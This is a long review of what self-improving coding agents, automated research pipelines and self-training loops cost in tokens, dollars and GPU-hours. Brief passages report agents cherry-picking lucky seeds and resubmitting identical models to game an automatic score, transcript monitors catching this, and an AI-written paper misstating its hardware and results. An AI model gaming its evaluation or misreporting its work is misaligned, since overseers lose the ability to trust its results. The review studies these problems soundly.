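In both SICA and the DGM, a new candidate goes straight into a fixed block of tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that an agent that fails nine tasks in a row keeps being tested, while a more promising older agent gets no tests. At each step, their system, HGM, either creates one new candidate or runs one existing agent on one task.

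HGM makes a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, where N is the number of evaluations so far. Otherwise, it tests an existing agent. After 800 evaluations, this rule allows about 55 agents, with an average of 14 or 15 tests each. If every agent were tested on 60 tasks, 800 evaluations would cover 13 agents.

HGM also chooses parents differently. A high-scoring agent can have poor offspring, and a mediocre one can start a successful line, so HGM judges an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants:

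**estimated value of agent a = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade)**

To choose which agent to modify, it draws a plausible success rate at random for each agent and picks the one with the highest draw, rather than always picking the agent with the highest value. The range it draws from is wide if the agent's clade has had few tests and narrow if it has had many. This method, called Thompson sampling, gives little-tested agents a chance without spending much on them.

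Wang and colleagues tested the idea by measuring how well each system's criterion predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. When they weighted each prediction by the number of tests behind it, the correlation on 60 SWE-bench tasks was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA's criterion and 0.29 for the DGM's. Without the weights, HGM's lead on those tasks was much smaller (0.51 against 0.44 and 0.41), though its lead on Polyglot was larger.

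They then gave all three methods the same starting agent, the same models and up to 800 evaluations. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. For Polyglot, two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder filled these two roles.

| Method | SWE-bench score (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
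| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, SICA stalled after 360 evaluations because its prompts had outgrown the model's length limit. HGM beat the DGM there by two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The gap in compute was much larger, with the DGM using 2.4 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as many on Polyglot.

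CPU-hours, however, measure how long a method held ordinary processors, which are the cheap part of a scaffold loop. HGM probably saved most of them by starting a new job on each processor as soon as the last one finished, whereas the DGM waits for a batch of tests. All three methods had the same allowance of evaluations, so the API bill may have fallen by much less than the CPU-hours. It could even have risen, because HGM has to pay for GPT-5 to write more candidates for the same number of tests.

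The only dollar figure is about $5,000 for the experiments on "all three methods" together. If that amount covers only the comparison in the table, it paid for about 4,360 evaluations at $1.15 each, including modifications. Wang and colleagues also ran HGM alone for 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. If the $5,000 includes that run, the average falls to about $0.40. Both estimates are far below the DGM's $5.83 per SWE-bench task, and the most obvious reason is the cheaper models. The total may also omit GPU time, because the Polyglot experiments used a compressed copy of Qwen3-Coder, and researchers usually run such copies on their own chips.

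HGM's long run used ten times as many evaluations as its run in the comparison but gained 8 points instead of 17, raising the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The two runs had different starting agents and test sets, but a better starting agent does leave a scaffold loop less to improve. The gain carried over to SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, where the agent solved 49.0% with GPT-5 mini, compared with 44.0% for its ancestor. Replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 raised that to 57.3%, so the better base model added 8.3 points, compared with 5 from the 8,000 evaluations.

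Running tests in parallel also biases early scores, because easy tasks finish first and an agent with few results looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks before their scores dropped quickly, and the bias disappeared only after about 50 tests. Running only 14 or 15 tests per agent on average therefore saves money partly by accepting misleading early scores.

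Darzi and colleagues (October 2026) try to economize further by predicting the value of an edit before testing it. Their runs still used 8,496 or 9,280 evaluations each, more than HGM's longest run. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a benchmark of short Python problems, the interval for the gain over HGM's way of selecting parents includes zero, so prediction may have helped there or may have had no benefit.

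### Group-Evolving Agents share what they learn

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) kept the testing much as it was in the DGM but tried to get more out of each result. In the DGM, a useful tool that appears in one branch of the family tree never reaches the others. Group-Evolving Agents (GEA) picks two parents at a time and pools their code changes, task logs and test results. Each parent then modifies itself using the whole pool. GEA picks parents by multiplying each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the set of tasks it solves differs from those of its nearest neighbours.

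Weng and colleagues estimate that a full run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. They give the same figures for their rerun of the DGM, because both methods produced the same number of agents and testing was the main expense. The SWE-bench run produced 60 agents, two in each of 30 iterations, and the Polyglot run produced 40.

The cost per candidate on SWE-bench was about $217, 21% less than the original DGM's $275. The total cost fell by 41%, and more than half of that $9,000 saving came from making 60 agents rather than 80. Using a cheaper model explains much of the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 modified and tested the first 40 agents, and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same for the last 20, while o1 analysed the results throughout.

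The $13,000 estimate also leaves little room for the full evaluation. Testing all 60 agents on 60 tasks would cost $12,200 at the published prices of $120 per agent with Haiku and $370 with Sonnet. In the third stage, the two best agents attempt all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the extra 440 tasks would cost about $2,700 per agent with Sonnet. Either many agents failed the 10-task screen, or the estimate leaves out the third stage.

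For the same money, GEA scored 71.0% on SWE-bench and the rerun DGM scored 56.7%. On Polyglot they scored 88.3% and 68.3%. The SWE-bench gap is less certain than it looks, because the two scores can't come from the same number of tasks. A score of 56.7% is 34 out of 60 and is impossible on 500 tasks, while 71.0% is 355 out of 500 and is impossible on 60. GEA's third-best agent allows a fairer comparison. It scored 63.3%, or 38 out of 60, which is four more tasks than the DGM's best agent solved. GEA is still ahead, but by a smaller margin, and each method was run only once.

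Part of the 51-point gain over the starting score of 20.0% probably came from the switch to Sonnet, which on its own would have cost only a higher price per task. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, because both used Sonnet for the last third of the run.

Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in agents' code and counted the iterations each method needed to repair them. GEA needed 1.4 on average and the DGM 5. If every GEA iteration produces and tests two agents, as in the main experiment, GEA needs about 2.8 candidates per repair and the DGM 5. The saving in money would then be roughly half of what it would be if an iteration cost the same in both methods.

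### Hyperagents make the improvement procedure editable

The DGM can't change the prompt that tells o1 how to propose improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the program, and it can edit both. The system should therefore work outside coding, where skill at the task doesn't imply skill at rewriting code.

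The cost estimate, given in tokens, is about 83.6 million over 100 iterations, with about 33 million for self-modification and 50.6 million for testing. Proposing changes took about 39% of the tokens, a far larger share than is usual under the formula, because the tests were light. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the changes. GPT-4o took most of the tests, which consisted of predicting whether a conference had accepted each of 100 research papers.

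At list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.5, and $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, the run would cost between about $225 (if every token were input) and $1,000 (if every token were output). The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since agents read much more than they write. This is an estimate, and the 83.6 million tokens leave out at least two things:

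- In the second task of the same run, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour, and a training program then uses it to teach the robot to walk. Writing six of these takes only 6,000 tokens, but each one starts a training job whose computing time has no place in a token count.
- The estimate allows for 100 training papers per iteration. The loop ranks parents by their results on 100 separate validation papers, which would add nearly 50 million tokens if every candidate attempted them.

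Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times, so the main result alone took about 418 million tokens by their own estimate. The repetition also makes their results more informative than most. In coding, making the procedure editable brought no visible gain. Over 80 iterations with the DGM's own models, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the original DGM had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%. In paper review, median accuracy reached 71.0%, compared with 59.0% for a DGM whose prompt the researchers had rewritten by hand for the task, but the difference was not statistically significant. The starting agent scored zero because of a formatting failure, so the early iterations went partly to learning how to submit an answer.

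The strongest argument for the extra expense is that parts of the agents can be reused. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the rewriting part of agents from finished runs and applied it, unchanged, to a new task, grading Olympiad mathematics, for 50 iterations. The median gain in accuracy was 62 points, compared with zero for the original rewriting part. Transferring only the task-solving part gave a median of 10 points. The initial agent again started from zero because of formatting, which inflates the 62-point gain. As with the Self-Taught Optimizer's improvers, a user could spread the cost of one search over many later ones.

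### The Red Queen Gödel Machine pays for a moving evaluator

All of these systems need a fixed benchmark. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve along with the agents, so the loop can work on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing papers.

The search runs in periods called epochs. Within each epoch, one fixed AI evaluator grades all the agents, while the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on human judgements, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers. If a rival does better than the current evaluator on that test, it takes over at the end of the epoch. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators can't be added together.

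Erasure means paying for some grades twice. The Red Queen machine limits this by keeping the papers or proofs that agents have already written, so that the new evaluator only has to regrade them, and by regrading an old agent only when the search returns to it. It also spaces the replacements further and further apart. If each epoch ends after ρ times as many evaluations as the last and the whole search has B evaluations, regrading affects at most

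**ρ × B / (ρ − 1)**

records. For a search of 1,000 evaluations with doubling intervals, that is at most 2,000 regradings. If the evaluator could change after every single evaluation, the number would grow with the square of B.

The baseline, HGM-H, combines Hyperagents with HGM's search and keeps its evaluator fixed. Iacob and colleagues measure cost in "blended" tokens, which count each output token as five input tokens to match typical prices. GPT-5.5 did the work in these two domains at a low reasoning setting.

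| Task and agent | Blended tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper writing, fixed evaluator | 42.5 million | 21.8% of papers accepted |
| Paper writing, Red Queen, best all-round agent | 44.6 million | 38.8% |
| Paper writing, Red Queen, best specialist | 221.8 million | 40.5% |
| Proof writing, fixed evaluator | 21.5 million | 3.73 out of 7 |
| Proof writing, Red Queen, best all-round agent | 37.9 million | 3.73 |
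| Proof writing, Red Queen, best specialist | 88.0 million | 4.33 |

These totals cover the search only until it first reaches the agent's best score, so they understate what the complete run consumed. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens for Opus 4.7 and five times as much for output. At those prices, 221.8 million blended tokens would cost about $1,100 and 42.5 million would cost about $210, before any discount for cached input.

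In paper writing, nearly all of the improvement came at almost no extra cost. The specialist used five times as many tokens as the all-round agent for another 1.7 points, well inside the margin of error. The four AI reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the specialist's papers, so the percentages rank the writers but don't measure how good the papers are. In proof writing, the specialist cost four times as much as the fixed-evaluator agent. Its score was barely distinguishable from the 4.07 of a hand-designed pipeline, which needed no search.

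Code can already be tested automatically, so an evolving code reviewer is an extra expense. It seems to have been worth the expense on Polyglot, where the Red Queen coder solved 71.7% of held-out tasks, against 69.9% for the baseline, and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coder used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the baseline. Those scores are consistent with a held-out set of 28 tasks, which would make the gap two tasks. GPT-6 Astra in a simple scaffold passed 68.8% at low effort and 83.0% at high effort, so a user could get about the same accuracy without a search by paying for more reasoning on every task. The search is worth its price only if the evolved coder is then used on enough tasks.

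### Cheaper models for the tests

Because tests outnumber modifications, using a cheaper model to take the tests saves more than using one to write the code. HGM already assigns the two jobs to different models. Iacob and colleagues used one cheaper model, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra, for both jobs in their version of the robot task. They report matching the results of Hyperagents, which had used Sonnet 4.5, at 3.85 to 4.33 times lower cost. They had also changed the search method, so the result isn't due to the model alone. Adding obstacles to the robot's path as the search went on raised the token count by 11%, from 48.3 to 53.8 million, and the score by 19%.

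A separate experiment isolates the effect of the cheaper model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, by giving it only the paper-writing and reviewing tasks during the search. The Mendel Gödel Machine uses a loop built on a small open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without an API bill.

The savings are limited because rewriting the agent needs a powerful model, even though Robeyns and colleagues found that much smaller ones could solve many of their test problems. The Self-Taught Optimizer's trouble with GPT-3.5 had already suggested this limit. As testing gets cheaper, rewriting the agent becomes the larger part of the total cost.

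The table below gives figures for single runs. "Missing" means the authors don't give that number with their main results for the run. Candidate counts exclude the starting agent.

| Run | Model taking the tests | Candidates | Evaluations | Dollars | Tokens or CPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, SWE-bench subset and three other benchmarks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | 15 | missing | about $7,000 | 0.22–0.30 million tokens per problem | 17% to 51% on SWE-bench |
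| HGM, 60 SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 mini | missing | 800 | missing | 517 CPU-hours | 40.0% to 56.7% |
| HGM, all of SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5 mini | missing | 8,000 | missing | missing | 53.2% to 61.4% |
| GEA, SWE-bench | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | missing | about $13,000 | missing | 20.0% to 71.0% |
| GEA, Polyglot | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 40 | missing | about $1,500 | missing | 38.2% to 88.3% |
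| Hyperagents, paper review and robot rewards | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | missing | missing | 83.6 million tokens | 0% to 71.0% on paper review |
| Red Queen, paper writing (specialist) | GPT-5.5 | missing | missing | missing | 221.8 million blended tokens | 40.5% accepted, against 21.8% for the baseline |
| Red Queen, proof writing (specialist) | GPT-5.5 | missing | missing | missing | 88.0 million blended tokens | 4.33 out of 7, against 3.73 for the baseline |

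## The cost of automated research pipelines

Unlike the agents in the previous sections, which rewrite their own code, an automated research pipeline proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments to test them, and writes up the results, usually as a paper on AI. API costs range from less than a dollar per paper in 2024 to more than $1,000 in 2026. These are the costs of producing a paper, whose results may not be correct or useful.

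### Where the money goes at each step

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline from the company Sakana AI. First, a language model reads a broad topic and proposes ideas, searching a database of papers to check whether anyone has tried them before. This step uses API calls and no GPU time.

The experiments come next, in four stages: a working prototype, the tuning of its settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. In each stage the system builds a tree of attempts. For every attempt, a model writes a plan and code through API calls, and running the code usually takes GPU time. A model then writes a program to plot the results, and another model that can read images checks the plots. If the code crashes or a plot is misleading, the system marks the attempt as buggy and may later spend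 more to repair it. Otherwise, it may spend more to refine it. At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiment with several random seeds, which uses GPU time but hardly any tokens.

The last two stages run until the computing budget runs out, and if the main experiments finish well ahead of schedule, the system suggests more complex ones. Researchers therefore largely choose the cost of such a run in advance, and a low cost may only mean that they set a small budget.

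Writing the paper also takes API calls. One model drafts the text in a single pass, a reasoning model revises it, and the vision model compares the figures with their captions. Some pipelines end with an automated review. Each review cost $0.25 to $0.50 in the first version of the system, introduced in *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024).

### Papers for $15 in 2024

That first version is the source of the claim that an AI system can write a research paper for $10 to $15. Lu and colleagues ran it on three topics: diffusion models that draw simple two-dimensional shapes, small language models, and grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Each topic had a human-written code template, and each run began with about 50 ideas. The table shows the total for the three runs with each base model, and the cost per paper is the reported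 total divided by the number of papers.

| Base model | Ideas | Finished papers | Reported cost | Cost per paper | Mean review score by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 83 | about $750 | $9 | 3.4–4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 45 | about $900 | $20 | 2.9–3.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 90 | about $30 | $0.33 | 3.1–3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 72 | about $360 | $5 | 2.0–2.3 |

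DeepSeek Coder wrote the most papers, at the lowest cost per paper, but they often lacked sections or results. Comparing models by cost per paper favours those that finish papers, regardless of their quality. GPT-4o was expensive partly because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language for scientific papers. Of its 154 ideas, 69 led to working experiments but only 45 to papers.

The totals can't include the GPUs at any normal price, because a whole DeepSeek run cost about $10 and each run used eight H100s for about 12 hours, or 96 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the chips would add $192 to each run and raise the cost of a Claude paper from about $9 to $16. Lu and colleagues note that cheaper chips would probably have taken a similar amount of time, because the experiments made little use of the H100s.

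The scores use the scale of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference where accepted papers average about 6. The highest score was a 6, in one of the Claude runs. If only one paper earned it, the three Claude runs cost $750 in total for a single paper at that level. The scores come from the system's own reviewer and are weak evidence either way. On 500 real conference papers, the reviewer's score had a correlation of only 0.18 with the average human score, although the correlation between two human reviewers was even lower (0.14).

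Lu and colleagues advise readers to treat the system's papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their content at face value. In one paper they examined closely, the system named a type of chip it hadn't used and described a slightly worse result as a 3.3% improvement. They attribute some of the weaknesses to cost, because they could afford only a few experiments per idea. As a result, the system often couldn't compare methods fairly, for example by giving each the same computing time. The price was low partly because the system skipped work that a careful reviewer would ask for.

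An independent test, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), found an even lower price. It applied the system to recommender systems, which suggest products or films, and produced seven manuscripts for $42, or $6 each. The other five of the 12 ideas failed. People, mainly one undergraduate, also spent about 25 hours, not counting the initial setup. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that labour would cost $500, or about $71 per manuscript, about 12 times the $6.

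The 2025 version no longer needs a template for each topic, and one of its papers passed peer review. The system proposed about 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues chose three. They ran the pipeline several times on each idea with different seeds, picked the best manuscript for each and submitted the three to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, another leading conference. One received an average score of 6.33 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as arranged beforehand. They report that workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions, so one acceptance in three is below the usual rate.

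The researchers' account of the experiment gives neither the number of seeds nor a cost. If they had run five seeds for each of the three ideas, a number made up for illustration, they would have needed 15 complete runs to get one accepted paper, and someone would have had to read 15 manuscripts to choose three. When the researchers examined the accepted paper's code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and testing, which could make its results unreliable. Their summary of the workshop reviewers' criticisms doesn't mention this flaw.

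Prices for similar pipelines are hard to find. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys dozens of experiments in automated AI research and lists each system's task and who judged the output, but no costs. The survey includes Agent Laboratory, in which several agents divide up the literature review, experiments and report, with optional human feedback between stages. It also includes Intology's Zochi, which produced a paper that the language-technology conference ACL accepted in 2025. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

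### Longer projects in 2026

Kirgis and colleagues also ran a stricter test than blind peer review. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results as if for NeurIPS. One question was about controlling a language model's personality by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when changes in the data have made a model that predicts from tables unreliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits, a separate allowance of GPU time and web access.

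The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents spent roughly $1,000 and $1,230 on API calls, just over a third and about 41% of their API budgets, and also used hundreds of GPU-hours. Each paper cost about a hundred times as much in API calls as an AI Scientist paper from 2024. Human experts on the exact question graded the newer papers, whereas a language model graded the older ones, so the scores don't show that the newer papers were worse.

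The money did buy competent engineering. The agents debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code that reproduced their results. They were much worse at deciding which experiments were worth running. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, and dropped them after weak results. They ended up with long, heavily qualified reports of what hadn't worked. The agent studying the personality question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

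A bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents stopped with more than half of their API money left even though their instructions encouraged them to use it. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. It instead used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write its paper, which had most of the same faults.

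Two graded papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The team's core members disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The result applies to the models of mid-2026, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer ones. The API figures exclude two pilot runs, the GPU time and the work of the experts, who need days for a review of this depth.

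*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports the cost of another long project in GPU-hours. The project used one agent to design an image-recognition network that compares an image's features with each other, instead of comparing its regions as such networks usually do. Over ten weeks the agent tried about 100 changes, one at a time, and kept a change only if it beat the best version so far. The roughly 150 training jobs used about 2,400 GPU-hours, 25 times as many as a 50-idea run of the AI Scientist. The median substantive job took about 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. At a hypothetical price of $1 to $3 per GPU-hour, the total would be $2,400 to $7,200. The price range is wide because the shared cluster had several generations of chips.

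Partly to save tokens, the researchers told the agent early on to end its turn after submitting each job instead of checking the queue. A signal restarted it when the job finished.

One early change produced about 80% of the gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and dozens of later experiments added little. Progress resumed when the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and changed its instructions. The final design was usable but below the state of the art on ImageNet, a much larger benchmark. Safdar and Saadeldin don't claim that the agent was cheaper than a person or that it could generally replace one. They list nine interventions of their own, from the first research brief to the decision to stop.

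### Research that a test can score

The strongest evidence that automated research can be cheap comes from two Anthropic studies on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Both measured success with an automatic test, so nobody had to check every result by hand.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's answers as a guide. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

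**PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (score of a strong model trained on correct answers − weak model's score)**

A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means the strong model did as well as if it had seen the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 agent-hours. The total cost was about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers tokens and model training.

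A later Anthropic study puts the cost of a human researcher at $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, excluding GPU time. By this estimate, the agents cost about as much as the people but recovered four times as much of the gap.

It is less clear how meaningful the 0.97 result is. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them cherry-picking lucky random seeds. The researchers tried two methods on other kinds of data, and one worked on both mathematics and code while the other worked only on mathematics. They also moved one of the top methods to Anthropic's production training system with Claude Sonnet 4, but its half-point gain was within the noise. The $18,000 seems to cover only one team of nine agents, although the researchers also ran a second team without assigned research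 directions, which did worse.

The later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for training methods that reduced it in a small open-weight model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. A method was rejected if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

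An agent in this study cost about $4 an hour in API calls, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960 per fault. Training about 150 methods for half an hour each adds 75 GPU-hours, and testing them takes additional GPU time. The $4 rate excludes GPU time and the earlier study's $22 rate includes it, so automated research didn't necessarily become five times cheaper.

Before the search began, four other agents wrote a survey of earlier work for all five to use. The agents also shared their findings on a forum. In an experiment on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a shared literature review is worth the tokens it uses.

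For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, at $150 an hour. On all seven faults the researchers covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours. Those hours cost about $130 in API calls if all five agents worked throughout, while a human proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their methods and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random error in the test, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents, who achieved 85% of the possible improvement, with the human researchers, who achieved 20%, but that 20% is the average of six proposals. The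 agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human one.

Supervision also used tokens. A model read each method's code before it ran, and other models scanned the agents' transcripts afterwards for cheating. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

### From cost per paper to cost per valid result

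A cost per paper counts all papers equally, whether they are right or wrong. The more useful figure is the cost per valid result. Suppose that one attempt costs c, a share q of attempts leads to a finished paper and a share v of the finished papers is valid. Someone has to check every finished paper, because nobody knows beforehand which ones are valid. If checking takes h hours at a wage of w, then

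**cost per valid result = c / (q × v) + (h × w) / v**

The AI Scientist's runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet supply two of the inputs. With GPU time at the invented $2 an hour, each of the 154 ideas cost about $8.60, and 54% of them became papers. The other inputs are invented: one paper in ten is valid, and an expert who earns $50 an hour needs four hours to check a paper. The result is

$8.60 / (0.54 × 0.1) + (4 × $50) / 0.1 ≈ $160 + $2,000 = $2,160

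The total of about $2,160 is 135 times the $16 that a paper cost to produce. Checking accounts for 93% of it, so even free tokens and chips would save only $160. The total also depends heavily on the share of papers that are valid, which published studies rarely measure.

| Share of papers that are valid (invented) | Producing the papers | Checking them | Cost per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
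| 50% | $32 | $400 | about $430 |
| 10% | $160 | $2,000 | about $2,160 |
| 2% | $800 | $10,000 | about $10,800 |

An automated reviewer could lower the cost, as staged evaluation does for coding agents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it passes 80% of valid papers and 20% of invalid ones. Of 100 papers, 10 of them valid, it would pass 8 valid and 18 invalid ones. Producing the 100 papers costs $1,600, reviewing them costs at most $50, and checking the 26 that pass costs $5,200, so the 8 valid results would cost about $860 each.

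The size of the saving depends on how well the reviewer can tell good papers from bad, and there is little evidence on that. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer correctly rejected draft after draft, but, as the researchers point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same.

The formula is undefined when no paper is valid, because v is zero. The two rejected papers cost about $2,200 in API calls between them, but that total doesn't establish what a valid paper would cost. Two failures also can't establish the success rate, because an agent that succeeded 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about one time in 20.

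When a test can score the results automatically, h falls almost to zero, which is why the Anthropic figures look so good. Those figures still depend on what counts as a valid result. The $18,000 paid for a method that did very well on a held-out test, but the one method the researchers tried in production brought no measurable gain.

### Is automated research cheap?

Those who call automated research cheap can also point to its speed and volume. Agents can work in parallel, and Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of them could do months of human research in hours. At $16 a paper, 100 papers cost $1,600, and one good idea among them could repay that, so a low success rate might not matter. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* includes an estimate that the system works 3 to 11 times faster than a human researcher, at negligible cost.

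Critics reply that the papers aren't good enough, as the two expert rejections suggest, and that published successes are a selection. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many cheap papers and report only the acceptances. Peer review is noisy enough for this to work. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a worthless paper had a hypothetical 5% chance of acceptance, 20 of them at $15 each would cost $300 and have a 64% chance of at least one acceptance.

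The need for human supervision is the strongest objection to the argument from volume. At four hours each, checking 100 papers takes 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that checking may also work less well than it does for human research. Agents that optimise for approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and copies of one model may all make the same mistakes. If so, people would have to spend longer on each paper and would still overestimate how many are valid.

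Wen and colleagues argue that if people design a good test, agents can search for solutions without anyone checking each attempt by hand. The researchers say they put substantial effort into designing their test to prevent cheating, and the $18,000 doesn't include that effort.

Published data show that agents can write the code, run the experiments and draft a manuscript for between a few dollars and a few thousand. On a problem with a good automatic test, they can also beat a short human effort at a similar price. For open-ended research, the cost of a valid result is still unknown, because no single study here reports all three of the number of attempts, the share that were valid and the hours of checking. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* gives the human hours but not the share of papers that were valid. Kirgis and colleagues had experts judge the papers but didn't estimate the cost of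 the experts' time.

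## The cost of loops that train a model

A loop that rewrites a scaffold can test a new candidate as soon as the base model has written it, because the candidate is only a changed program. A loop that changes the model's weights has to train each candidate first, which is partly why the Darwin Gödel Machine left the weights alone. In the accounting formula, training compute then moves inside the brackets:

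**run cost = candidates × (cost of proposing + cost of training + cost of testing)**

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a small language model in 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips for about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is 24.3 GPU-hours at $3.00 each, about what an H100 cost to rent in early 2026.

### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL. Given a new passage or puzzle, the model writes a "self-edit": training examples for itself, or settings such as how fast to learn. A short round of further training, called fine-tuning, applies the self-edit, and the updated model takes a test. An outer loop then trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked.

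Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, learned to solve puzzles from ARC. It wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 training puzzles, so each round of the outer loop took 165 fine-tuning runs. Each updated model then answered one test question. Making a candidate therefore cost much more than testing it, whereas a scaffold loop spends most of its money on testing.

SEAL also can't reuse old results. Whether a self-edit helps depends on the weights it is applied to, so scores from an earlier version of the model may no longer hold. After each update, the loop has to write new self-edits with the current model, train on them and test the results.

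Zweiger and colleagues kept the cost down by using a small model and training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's frozen original weights. If each fine-tuning run took one minute on an H100, a figure invented for illustration, a round would use 2.75 GPU-hours and cost about $8. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same round on a model 30 times larger would cost about $250.

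The outer loop raised the share of the model's self-edits that led to a correct answer on eight new puzzles from 20% to 72.5%, or from 8 to 29 of 40 attempts, with five attempts per puzzle. The researchers already knew the model could solve these puzzles with the right settings, and the best settings designed by people still did better. In a second experiment, the model had to absorb a passage and then answer questions without seeing it. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the training data it wrote worked better than data written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Each new passage needs its own fine-tuning run, so the method still adds costs after the outer loop has finished.

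### Self-play

In self-play, a model plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to write or grade the training data. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 26 new games and added them to three that people had written for an earlier method.

Training had two stages. In the first, called distillation, a smaller model learned to imitate the recorded reasoning and moves of a larger model (Qwen3-32B) that played the games against itself. In the second, the smaller model played against a copy of itself for 200 updates. The study used about 14,000 GPU-hours on chips whose listed specifications match the H100, so the estimates below use the $3 price.

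| Part of the GameSmith study | Runs | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main self-play runs | 12 | 9,100 | $27,300 |
| Extra self-play runs with a different sampling method | 8 | 4,200 | $12,600 |
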